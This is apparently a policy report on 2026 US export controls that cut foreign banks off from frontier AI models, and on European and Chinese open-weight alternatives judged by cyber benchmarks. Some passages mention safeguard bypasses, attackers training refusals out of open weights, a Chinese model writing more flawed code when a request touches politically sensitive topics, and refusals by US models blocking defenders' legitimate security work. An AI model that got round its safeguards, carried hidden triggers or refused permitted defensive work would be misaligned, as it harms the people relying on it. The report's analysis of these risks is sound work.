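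It is also unclear what the government was controlling. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. The rule would have given eighteen close allies preferential treatment, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before its main obligations began. Copying weights to a foreign computer looks much more like an ordinary export than answering a question from abroad does. The June letter instead seems to treat the model itself as "technology", which the law defines as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, but Lutnick did not identify that item.

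The government had some legal support. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give this concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. An order limited to users in those countries would have been easier to defend than one that also covered France and Canada.

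Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. On 18 June members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to explain it, saying it appeared to be a significant new use of export powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Now that the controls have been lifted, a court has less reason to rule on them, and the government's claim to this power may stay untested for some time. These legal doubts give banks little reassurance, because Anthropic obeyed the order the same night despite disagreeing with it, and most suppliers facing criminal penalties would do the same.

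### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, an executive order set up a gentler procedure under which developers can volunteer their strongest models for official review before release. The order gave federal agencies until August to create a formal process for assessing models' cyber abilities, and it established a clearinghouse for them to handle information about vulnerabilities. The letter to Anthropic rested on export law, so the government could have sent it without the executive order.

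The two still affect each other, because a developer that has seen the government withdraw a competitor's product has a strong reason to cooperate voluntarily. On 26 June OpenAI gave officials the names of the partners that would receive GPT-5.6. It had complained that the reviews were not sustainable, and it called the arrangement a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

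If this works, banks could benefit, because a problem that officials find before launch is less likely to make them withdraw a model that banks already rely on. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, is also drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would need to do and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the bypass in the Amazon report would have scored very low on the first measure. But the scale would not bind the government, and these arrangements give foreign banks and their supervisors no say in who gets a model first.

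### Unlike an ordinary outage

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two academics at the University of Surrey, argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that existing business continuity plans did not cover what happened in June, because a supplier can't repair a withdrawal that the law requires. When a data centre fails, the supplier's engineers repair it, and customers can often move to another one in the meantime. In June, Anthropic improved its safeguards and negotiated, but only the government could decide when the service came back. Customers usually had no claim under their contracts.

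Switching cloud providers would not have restored a bank's access to Fable 5. A bank that used the model through Amazon, with Google or Microsoft as a backup, would have lost access through all three at once, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic, which supplied the model to all of them. The cloud platforms also regained the model later than Anthropic's own services, which had it back on 1 July while the company was still promising to restore it on the platforms "as quickly as possible".

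After a technical failure, service normally returns for all customers at about the same time. In June, however, whether a customer regained access depended on a government list, which Lutnick reserved the right to change "at any time". A bank that had paid its bills, followed the rules and urgently needed the model could still have had to wait because of where it was based. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach volatile and notes that the first "trusted" organisations were, unsurprisingly, all American.

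Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to use selective access to bargain with other countries. They point to the United Arab Emirates, which accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States. That deal mainly covered chips and data centres. Access to a hosted model would be even easier to bargain with, because a government can withdraw it after the customer has come to depend on it.

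### What banks lost

There is very little evidence that the order harmed banks. No bank appears to have reported a delayed repair, a failed service or a successful attack because of it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses which had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, but name no bank. Banks seldom discuss their security in public, so some may have had problems they never disclosed.

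Some banks and technology companies were still using the older Mythos Preview during the shutdown, according to anonymous sources cited in OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so at least some banks in Glasswing could keep scanning. Constantin found it unclear how Anthropic decided who kept the preview. American companies kept it while ENISA lost its promised access, so the order seems to have affected foreign organisations' access to a model it did not name.

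The timing also limited the damage. Both models had been released only three days earlier, so few banks would have rebuilt an important process around them. A similar order against a model that banks had used for a year would probably cause much more disruption.

How much a bank loses also depends on what it uses the model for. A bank with a 12-week backlog of confirmed flaws can do without its scanner for two or three weeks, because its engineers already have enough to fix. A bank that uses a model to check every software change before installation would have to delay the changes or skip the check. The loss would be most serious during an attack, if the security team was relying on the model to work out what the intruder had done.

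To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, and the classifier stayed in place after the order ended. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and an older model answers those instead. A bank that had no access to Mythos 5 and relied on Fable 5 to review its code therefore got back a slightly less useful tool.

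### Chokepoints and satellites

Woodward and Rogoyski see the June order as an example of what political scientists had already described in other industries. In 2019 Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that a country at the centre of an international network can watch what passes through it or cut others off. They called cutting others off the chokepoint effect. One of their examples was the messaging system that banks use to send each other payment instructions.

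The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the leading AI models, and all 50 top-ranked models come from those two countries. Almost everyone else reaches these models over a network, through a few companies that have to obey their own governments. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access has become part of a country's cyber defence and that another country can revoke it. They predict that affected countries will look for alternatives, and will look harder each time access is revoked. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

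The closest precedent Woodward and Rogoyski give is satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility led Europe to build its own system, Galileo, even though most of the countries involved were American allies. Russia revived its system, GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Together these systems cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think American assurances about AI would be even less credible, because the models belong to private companies that also answer to shareholders and creditors.

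The comparison with Galileo helps explain why allies want an alternative, but it is weaker evidence that they can build one. A navigation satellite launched today will still work well in ten years, while a model that matches the frontier today may be well behind within a year, so a European rival would need continual and very large investment. Galileo also took a long time to build, offering its first services only in 2016. Banks can't wait that long for protection against the next export-control order.

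In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had largely given up. This precedent is a good reason to doubt that the government could control models whose weights anyone can download. It is much less relevant to Mythos 5, because a customer loses access to a hosted model as soon as the developer closes the account, whereas a programmer abroad could keep a copy of an encryption program.

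### How serious was it?

Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from one case, but argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. The obvious objection is that the ban was short. The government negotiated, Anthropic changed its safeguards, and most users had Fable 5 back in under three weeks. Later events partly support Woodward and Rogoyski, because Anthropic now reviews applications for its highest tier of access together with the US government. This is much milder than a shutdown, but access has not returned to how it worked in early June, when a developer chose its foreign customers after consulting officials.

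Developers also need foreign revenue. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that this makes withdrawal commercially unattractive. It also gives companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI good reason to lobby against another order, but the June directive showed that commercial pressure can't stop one. This pressure may also give the least protection to the products that banks most want for cyber defence. Fable 5, which has an enormous number of users, returned worldwide on 1 July, while the few foreign partners using Mythos 5 regained access slowly. The main reason for the difference may be that Mythos 5 is the more dangerous model. Either way, banks can expect commercial pressure to do more to protect their access to Fable 5 than to Mythos 5.

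The strongest reply to concern about dependence is that most successful attacks still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched systems and stolen passwords. Woodward and Rogoyski largely accept this. They call dependence a future danger rather than an immediate one, and think that a country with limited money would almost certainly gain more security today from improving basic defences than from training a model. The same is true of most banks. Losing Mythos 5 for a few weeks, or even months, is unlikely to be the reason an attacker gets into a bank that has left old weaknesses unfixed.

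It is less reassuring for a bank that has dealt with those weaknesses and is looking for unknown flaws in its own code. Attackers can get around an export order by using stolen accounts, models from other countries or models they have already downloaded, and Anthropic's tests suggest that several of these models could do what alarmed the government. A bank that loses its best model for a long period therefore falls behind its attackers, even if nothing goes wrong on the day it loses access.

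Woodward and Rogoyski want the US government to publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies first and keep access open for defenders such as national security agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Exempting defenders on 12 June could have kept Mythos 5 running for the organisations using it to repair software. The government exempted American organisations after two weeks, which suggests that it could have prepared a list of exempt organisations in advance and included foreign banks.

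## Mistral and the attempt to build a European alternative

Mistral makes the closest thing Europe has to a cyber model of its own. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded the Paris company in 2023 after leaving Google DeepMind and Meta. In October 2026 it released Large 4, an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run them on their own machines. A bank that has done this can't lose the model overnight to an order like the one in June. But Large 4 needs American chips, and it is well behind the best US models at coding.

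### The work with BNP Paribas

BNP Paribas has been publicly working with Mistral since May on a European answer to Claude Mythos, according to The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security*. The article calls the project in effect a hedge for the whole continent, which overstates its reach, since only one bank is known to be taking part. It is unclear what the two companies have built, whether other banks have joined, or whether the ECB or any national supervisor is involved.

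In July, BNP Paribas extended its alliance with Mistral to private banking, which manages wealthy clients' money, according to Economía Digital's *BNP se alía con Mistral, la IA francesa que quiere competir* (2026). The commercial relationship is growing, but a tool for private bankers does not help find flaws in payment software.

Mistral says it trained Large 4 with help from companies in finance and several other industries. It also says it let cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state authorities test the model with reduced moderation before it published the weights. It isn't clear whether BNP Paribas was one of the testers.

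A bank could contribute a lot to such a project without paying to train the model. BNP Paribas's engineers know how banking software goes wrong, and could build test programs with known flaws for the model to find. They could also judge whether its patches would pass a bank's checks, which public tests don't measure.

### What Large 4 is and what it takes to run

Large 4 has about one trillion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that the model contains 128 "experts", or groups of parameters, and sends each token to four of them, plus one that handles every token. (Le Chonk is Mistral's nickname for the model.) The model therefore uses only 49 billion parameters on each token, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests.

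The model still needs a lot of memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them must stay loaded. If each parameter takes two bytes, the weights alone fill about 2,100 gigabytes, or 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. The bank also needs room for the code it is examining, so 16 chips would be a more realistic minimum. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 a chip. At that rate 16 chips would cost $480,000–800,000, though a small buyer might pay more. A large bank could easily afford this and a second set in another building in case the first fails, but a small bank would probably have to share.

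Mistral trained the model from scratch in its own European data centres on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Training took roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October. It then spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback on the results, and published the weights on 29 October.

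Banks can also use Large 4 as a hosted model, for which Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. A scan using 10 billion input tokens and one billion output tokens would cost $9,100, compared with $120,000 on Mythos 5.2. But a weaker model may need more tokens, or more attempts, to do the same job. The outside testing company Artificial Analysis found that a typical task cost over four times as much on the preview version of Large 4 as on other open models of about the same ability (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Mistral says the final version needs fewer tokens.

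### Cyber and coding scores

Mistral published all the Large 4 scores in the table, including those it credits to outside testers. The scores for Cybench and for reproducing and patching flaws come from the preview, and the others come from the final version.

| Test | Large 4 | Comparison | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Index: finding, reproducing and patching flaws | 51% | Best Chinese open-weight model shown: 57% | Artificial Analysis |
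| One part of the Cyber Index: reproducing a real flaw, then patching it | 82% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra: near zero | Artificial Analysis |
| Cybench: 40 exercises from security competitions | 93% | – | Mistral |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0: coding agents | 41% | Claude Mythos 5.1: 60.9% | Artificial Analysis |
| FrontierCode 2.0: would a maintainer accept the change? | 19.7% | Next-best open-weight model shown: 19.3% | Cognition, a coding company |
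| Blind comparison of code with Claude Opus 5.5 | Preferred 22% of the time | Opus preferred 78% of the time | Surge, for Mistral |

The 82% is the highest score of any model on that test, but Mistral explains that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. GPT-6 Astra has the skill, since it got through the AI Security Institute's hardened network in every completed run when its safeguards were off. Refusals can also distort an index that combines several tests. If an index averages three tests, a model that scores 80% on two and refuses the third gets 53%, the same as a model that scores 53% on all three. Large 4's place among the top five models on the Cyber Index, which Mistral announced with the preview, may be partly due to other models' refusals.

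What the comparison means for a bank depends on which versions of the US models it can use. If it can use only the ordinary versions, a refusal is as much of an obstacle as a lack of skill, and Large 4 is more useful for proving that a flaw exists. Hugging Face ran into such refusals in July, when OpenAI's models broke into its servers. According to Nolan, its team tried to investigate with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, and had to switch to a Chinese open model. But a bank with approved access to Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber learns almost nothing from the 82%, because those versions refuse much less. It would need scores for those versions instead.

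Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". But two Chinese open models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, score higher in Mistral's own chart of Cyber Index results. His claim about coding is closer to the truth, since Large 4 narrowly leads the other open models on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench and roughly ties with the best of them on Artificial Analysis's combined coding index.

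The coding gap between Large 4 and the US models matters because banks take longer to fix flaws than to find them. If a model finds a flaw but writes a poor patch, the bank's engineers still have to do most of the work. Large 4's low score on FrontierCode suggests that maintainers would reject most of its changes, and banks have more reason than most organisations to be strict about what they install.

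Small differences between these scores mean little. Franzen points out that results on DeepSWE, another coding test, depend on how the tester sets up each model. Mistral's own figures are also hard to compare. It reported 49.8% for the preview and 48% for the final version on the combined coding index, although the final version did much better on Terminal-Bench, one of the tests in the index. The tests had probably changed between the two measurements.

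Some of the other evidence comes from Mistral or its partners. Netzwoche's *Mistrals neues KI-Modell ist riesig, glänzt in Cybersecurity* (2026), citing the company's announcement, reports that Large 4 solved 18 of 19 timed security tasks within 40 minutes. The US consultancy Booz Allen said, in a statement that Mistral published, that the model matched other frontier cyber models on recall, the share of real flaws a model finds, in Booz Allen's internal test of source-code analysis. Booz Allen did not name the other models, and a model with high recall can still produce many false alarms for a bank's engineers to check. Maier reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Large 4 tenth of 23 models on general ability.

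### The version for Orange Cyberdefense

On 2 November Orange Cyberdefense, the security business of the French telecoms group Orange, announced early access to a variant of Large 4 tuned for security work. The company monitors, tests and defends other organisations' systems, so a bank could benefit from the variant without running a model itself.

Orange Cyberdefense plans to start with penetration testing and technical audits, where the model would help testers explore more ways of attacking a system. It will also use the model to investigate incidents by analysing the traces an intruder leaves and reconstructing the attack. Its experts will remain responsible for all critical actions, and what they learn will help improve the model. The computing will take place in Europe.

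The announcement contains no test scores and no date for the first service for customers. Orange Cyberdefense also says it will keep choosing the best products, whoever makes them, which is sensible but means it isn't committing to Mistral alone.

Mistral controls who gets its less restricted models, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Maier notes that Mistral has not published the version with reduced moderation and gives it only to vetted partners. It isn't clear whether this version is the same as Orange Cyberdefense's variant. A bank that Mistral turned down could still use the public weights and, if it had the staff, train them further on its own security tasks.

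Attackers can do that too. Mistral measured a refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious cyber requests, the highest among the open models it tested, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Maier adds that Mistral has already seen some misuse of the hosted version. It can adjust the safeguards there, but it can't monitor copies run by others. The extra danger from this release is probably modest, since attackers could already download models that score higher on the Cyber Index.

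### Who controls each layer

Mistral sells Large 4 as a foundation for "sovereign AI". The term can mean anything from complete self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers, so Woodward and Rogoyski ask instead which capabilities a country controls, at which layer, and at what cost. The table answers these questions for a French bank that runs Large 4 on its own machines.

| Layer | Who controls it | What the bank still depends on |
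|---|---|---|
| Chips | The bank owns its chips, but Nvidia designs them and Taiwan manufactures them | US permission and foreign factories for replacements |
| Data centre | The bank | Power, cooling and spare parts |
| Model | The bank controls its copy | Mistral, or another developer, for a better one |
| Operation | The bank | Staff who can run, secure and test the model |
| Data | The bank | Its own security |
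| Law | France and the EU for the bank and Mistral; the United States for chip exports | Mistral's licence terms |

By running the model itself, the bank avoids the risk that banks noticed most in June. Stock said business continuity was the top request from customers in finance and other regulated industries, who worry about losing access to closed models. If the US government ordered every American developer to stop serving France, the bank's copy of Large 4 would keep working. This protection requires enough chips to run the model and a local copy of the weights, because a government or a company can close a download site as easily as a hosted service.

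The bank also doesn't have to send its source code to anyone, and it decides how long to keep a version. Developers withdraw hosted models on their own schedules. Mistral (2025) lists its previous large model, Large 3, as deprecated from 31 October 2026, less than 11 months after release, and tells customers to use Large 4 for new work. A bank with its own copy can keep using the old model until it has tested the new one.

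Chips are the weakest layer. A government can't easily switch off chips that a bank already has, but it can stop the bank buying more. The US rule that the Trump administration dropped in 2025 would have capped imports of computing power in many countries, and a later administration could introduce a similar one. The effect would be slower than in June, because the bank would lose no capacity on the day of the order but would gradually fall behind as its chips aged and newer models needed more chips.

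The bank also takes on work that the supplier used to do. Its staff have to keep the model running, control who can use it and stop intruders getting hold of it, with no supplier to call if they make a mistake. Running the model locally also doesn't make it better at finding flaws. If many European banks relied on Large 4, a flaw in common software that the model tends to miss could go undetected in all of them.

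The licence lets companies use and modify the weights freely, but Maier reports that any company offering the model as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. A technology company that serves hundreds of small savings banks might therefore need Mistral's agreement before running one shared copy for all of them.

A bank without the staff for this can use Mistral's European service, which Mistral says it runs end to end under European law, independently of other digital service providers. The June order would not have interrupted this service either, because it applied to one American company. But the bank would again depend on a supplier for prices, uptime and the choice of model versions.

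### The cost of keeping up

Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run, counting hardware and energy, has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and 2.4 times a year since 2016. At the faster rate, a developer that spends $100 million this year would need $350 million next year and more than $1.2 billion the year after. At the slower rate, that last figure would be $576 million. Woodward and Rogoyski expect single runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. Staff, failed experiments and the data centre are extra costs.

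Nolan reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster in France. A typical frontier cluster now has about 100,000 chips, roughly 26 times as many as Mistral's, and draws 130–180 megawatts, 13–18 times as much power. About 90% of frontier computing power is in the United States and China, so everyone else has to compete using the remaining 10% or so.

The cost of reaching a given level of ability is falling quickly, however. Better methods halve the computing power needed about every eight months, so the same result takes an eighth as much after two years, and better chips reduce the cost further. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model. Large 4 fits this pattern fairly well, since it is a useful model trained on a small cluster but still trails the leaders.

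The EU's InvestAI programme aims to narrow the gap by raising €200 billion and paying for four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. These would match today's frontier clusters in size, but one American cluster already has 550,000 chips. Europe would still import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs about twice as much as America's. Richer programmes have similar limits. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly deployed $148 billion since early 2024 and produced its own open models, yet it still relies on American chips. About 70% of the national projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

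Woodward and Rogoyski suggest cheaper goals for countries without a frontier developer. Their cost estimates are rough orders of magnitude and apply to a state, not a bank.

| Form of control | What the money buys | Indicative cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running models | Domestic machines serving open-weight or licensed models to government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a foreign model |
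| Data and governance | Control of data and the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and institutional | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| National models | Further training of open-weight models for local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Needs that the global market ignores |
| Testing and talent | Independent tests and people who can operate and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use what is available |

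### Train a frontier model, or run the ones that exist?

Supporters of a European frontier effort can point out that every item in that table assumes American and Chinese developers will keep publishing good models. If they stopped, even a bank with excellent engineers and its own data centre would be left with an ageing model. Mistral gives Europe at least one source of models that neither the American nor the Chinese government controls. Stock calls the release "a turning point for Europe" because it lets Europe build on its own models as well as on applications of other people's models.

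They can also argue that a weaker model isn't enough against attackers who may use the best ones. Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". A model that is a year behind could miss flaws that an attacker's stronger model would find, and the bank would have no way of knowing. A credible European model might also strengthen the EU's position in talks with American developers, but only if it were good enough for banks to switch to.

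However, much defensive work doesn't need a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski give the examples of sorting logs, writing rules to detect attacks, deciding which patches to install first and reviewing code. In the British government trial, many models did about equally well at scanning public code. A better European model that found more flaws would also lengthen banks' repair queues unless it wrote better patches, and Large 4 is weakest at coding.

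Cost also favours running existing models over training new ones. By Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates, the $1 billion that one frontier training run may cost in 2027 could instead pay for $200 million of machines to run existing models, then $50 million a year of testing and skilled staff for 16 years. The machines would need replacing well before the 16 years were up, but even with several replacements, the money would fund operation for much longer than a newly trained model would stay current, which might be only about a year.

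The choice is less stark than this because the money comes from several budgets. Private investors in Mistral would not otherwise have paid for banks to patch their software. Public money and the banks' own security budgets could go to either use. For those budgets, running and testing existing models looks like the better first purchase, along with enough support for Mistral to maintain a European supply of open-weight models. Matching the American leaders every year would cost far more, and the benefit to banks is much less certain.

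The argument would change if a frontier model found many serious flaws in banks' private code that Large 4 misses. A bank with access to both models could test this by running them on the same programs, having the same engineers check the results, and counting the real flaws each model found and the patches that passed the bank's tests. BNP Paribas is well placed to run the Large 4 side of this comparison, and the ECB also supervises European units of American banks that have used Mythos.

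## Open-weight models as a fallback

A bank that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer or a foreign government later decides. The strongest open-weight models now come from China, and one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, attacks simulated networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5. A model like this can take over most of a bank's routine security work. But it may not be good enough for the hardest jobs, and keeping it ready costs much more than an account with a second supplier.

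### The July assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only as a hosted model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Mistral's Large 4. On 23 July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

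They used two tests. The first, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. In the early stages the model only has to reach the faulty code and crash the program. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The second was The Last Ones, the 32-step company network that Mythos Preview had faced in April. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

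| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | – | 20 on average |
| The Last Ones: average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones: complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the best two |

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the US average on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 could score 32% without finishing an exploit because the benchmark gives credit for the early stages. A bank that wants to prove a flaw is serious usually needs the later stages, so in July K3 would have been a poor fallback for that work, at least on software as well defended as Chrome. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found much the same.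 K3 sustained long attacks far better than GLM-5.2, but it had no verified successes on the company's hardest set of challenges.

The comparison has weaknesses. The testers could run only a few of their usual evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The testers had also switched off the US models' outer safeguards, while K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any task. A bank with only ordinary access to the US models would have found the gap smaller, because those models refuse much of this work.

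### The results for K3.1 Pro

In October Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more reinforcement learning, and it released the weights in November. On 8 December AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares the two models on three harder networks. The counts in the table come from Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

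| Network | K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: antivirus on every machine, attack starts inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced: patched machines, attack starts outside at a vulnerable website | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: hardened, with no planted way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, the differences of one success are too small to be meaningful. K3.1 Pro is still well behind the best closed models, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy in every completed run. The networks had no active defenders. AISI also did not test exploit development this time, so it isn't clear whether K3.1 Pro has overcome K3's main weakness.

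Moonshot said at the launch that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Yet the model refused none of AISI's tasks. This doesn't contradict Moonshot's claim, because a developer can make a model worse at attacking without training it to refuse. But outsiders can't tell how much Moonshot reduced these abilities without an unreduced version of the model for comparison.

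K3.1 Pro may also be good at writing repairs. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports scores of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Mistral's Large 4 scored 41% on the same test, but Artificial Analysis ran it for Mistral's model while Moonshot tested its own, so the gap between the two open models may be smaller than it looks.

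### A lag of four to seven months

AISI measures how far open-weight models trail by finding the closed model that scores about the same and counting the months between the two releases. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a test network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

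A lag in months doesn't measure the gap in ability, because a model five months behind can be much weaker when closed models are improving quickly. In July AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. K3.1 Pro made that jump about four and a half months after the release of Mythos 5. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

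For a bank that can use the strongest closed models, the lag is the time it has to make repairs before anyone can download a similar model. A four-month lag gives it about 17 weeks, which is enough to clear a 12-week repair queue but not one that takes 60 weeks because scans keep finding new flaws. Jamie Dimon's estimate of "a year or so" for JPMorgan's own applications is also much longer than the lag.

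A bank that installs an open-weight model on the day it comes out starts with defences 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. If the bank keeps that model for a year, it ends the year 16 to 19 months behind. Replacing the model every six months would limit the gap to 10 to 13 months, but the bank would have to test each new model before relying on it.

### Which jobs an older model can do

An older model is usually good enough for sorting security alerts, ranking patches and routine code review. A bank can check this for alerts by running the model on last year's and comparing its choices with what the analysts eventually found. To rank patches, a model mostly needs facts that the bank should already have, such as which systems run the software and whether they face the internet. A stronger model can't make up for an incomplete inventory of those systems. Routine code review looks for well-known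 kinds of mistake, and many of the models in the British government trial performed similarly at that.

A bank using an older model may miss flaws that an attacker with a newer one would find. Suppose a bank searches its payment program with K3.1 Pro and finds nothing serious. This is good evidence that an attacker using K3.1 Pro would also struggle, but much weaker evidence that an attacker using a newer model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, would. An older model may also fail where a newer one would succeed in linking several small flaws into a serious attack, or in proving that a suspected flaw is exploitable.

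It is less clear how well open models can investigate a break-in. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, which had to use a Chinese open model for its own investigation in July, thinks open models can outperform commercial ones at cyber defence. The company's business is distributing open models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But even if commercial models are better, an open model is more useful during an attack when the commercial ones refuse to help.

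Open models are also cheap enough to use every day. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. For Claude Opus 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. A bank that uses an open model for its routine work all year also tests its fallback before an emergency.

### Attackers, safeguards and Chinese code

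Attackers can download the same model and train away its safeguards, and Moonshot can't recall their copies. A bank that uses the model doesn't add to this danger, and it can attack a copy of its own network with the tool that criminals are likely to use. European banks that could not test themselves against Mythos in the spring can now run a roughly comparable test with K3.1 Pro. Each successful attack in AISI's tests cost only about $42.

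The model's origin is a harder problem. Running it on the bank's own machines, with no outside connection, stops it from sending data to China but doesn't show whether its training left it with unwanted behaviour. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, an older Chinese model, was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned subjects China's Communist Party considers sensitive, according to Just Security. At that upper limit, a rate of 20% would rise to 30%. Few requests about payment software mention such subjects, and a bank should test any patch a model writes. But a supervisor could reasonably ask how the bank knows that nothing else triggers the same behaviour, and no bank can yet answer that completely.

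According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous, and advises setting explicit limits. A bank should therefore let the model propose changes to critical systems but not apply them. The bank's lawyers also need to read the licence, because TechInformed reports that Moonshot published K3's weights under custom terms.

### The dispute over restricting Chinese models

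Kimi K3 cost much less than American models of similar general ability, and US companies were already moving to Chinese ones. Within days of its release, officials in Washington were discussing restrictions, and they had earlier plans to draw on. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would effectively have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. The White House also considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who opposed regulation had stopped both plans, but some of those officials had since left.

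The case for restriction rested partly on an allegation of theft. The administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, training one model on another's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for firms that did this covertly on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Fable 5 had been on sale for a total of less than three weeks when K3 came out, so any copying from it must have been quick. The administration said it still supported open-weight models and ordinary distillation.

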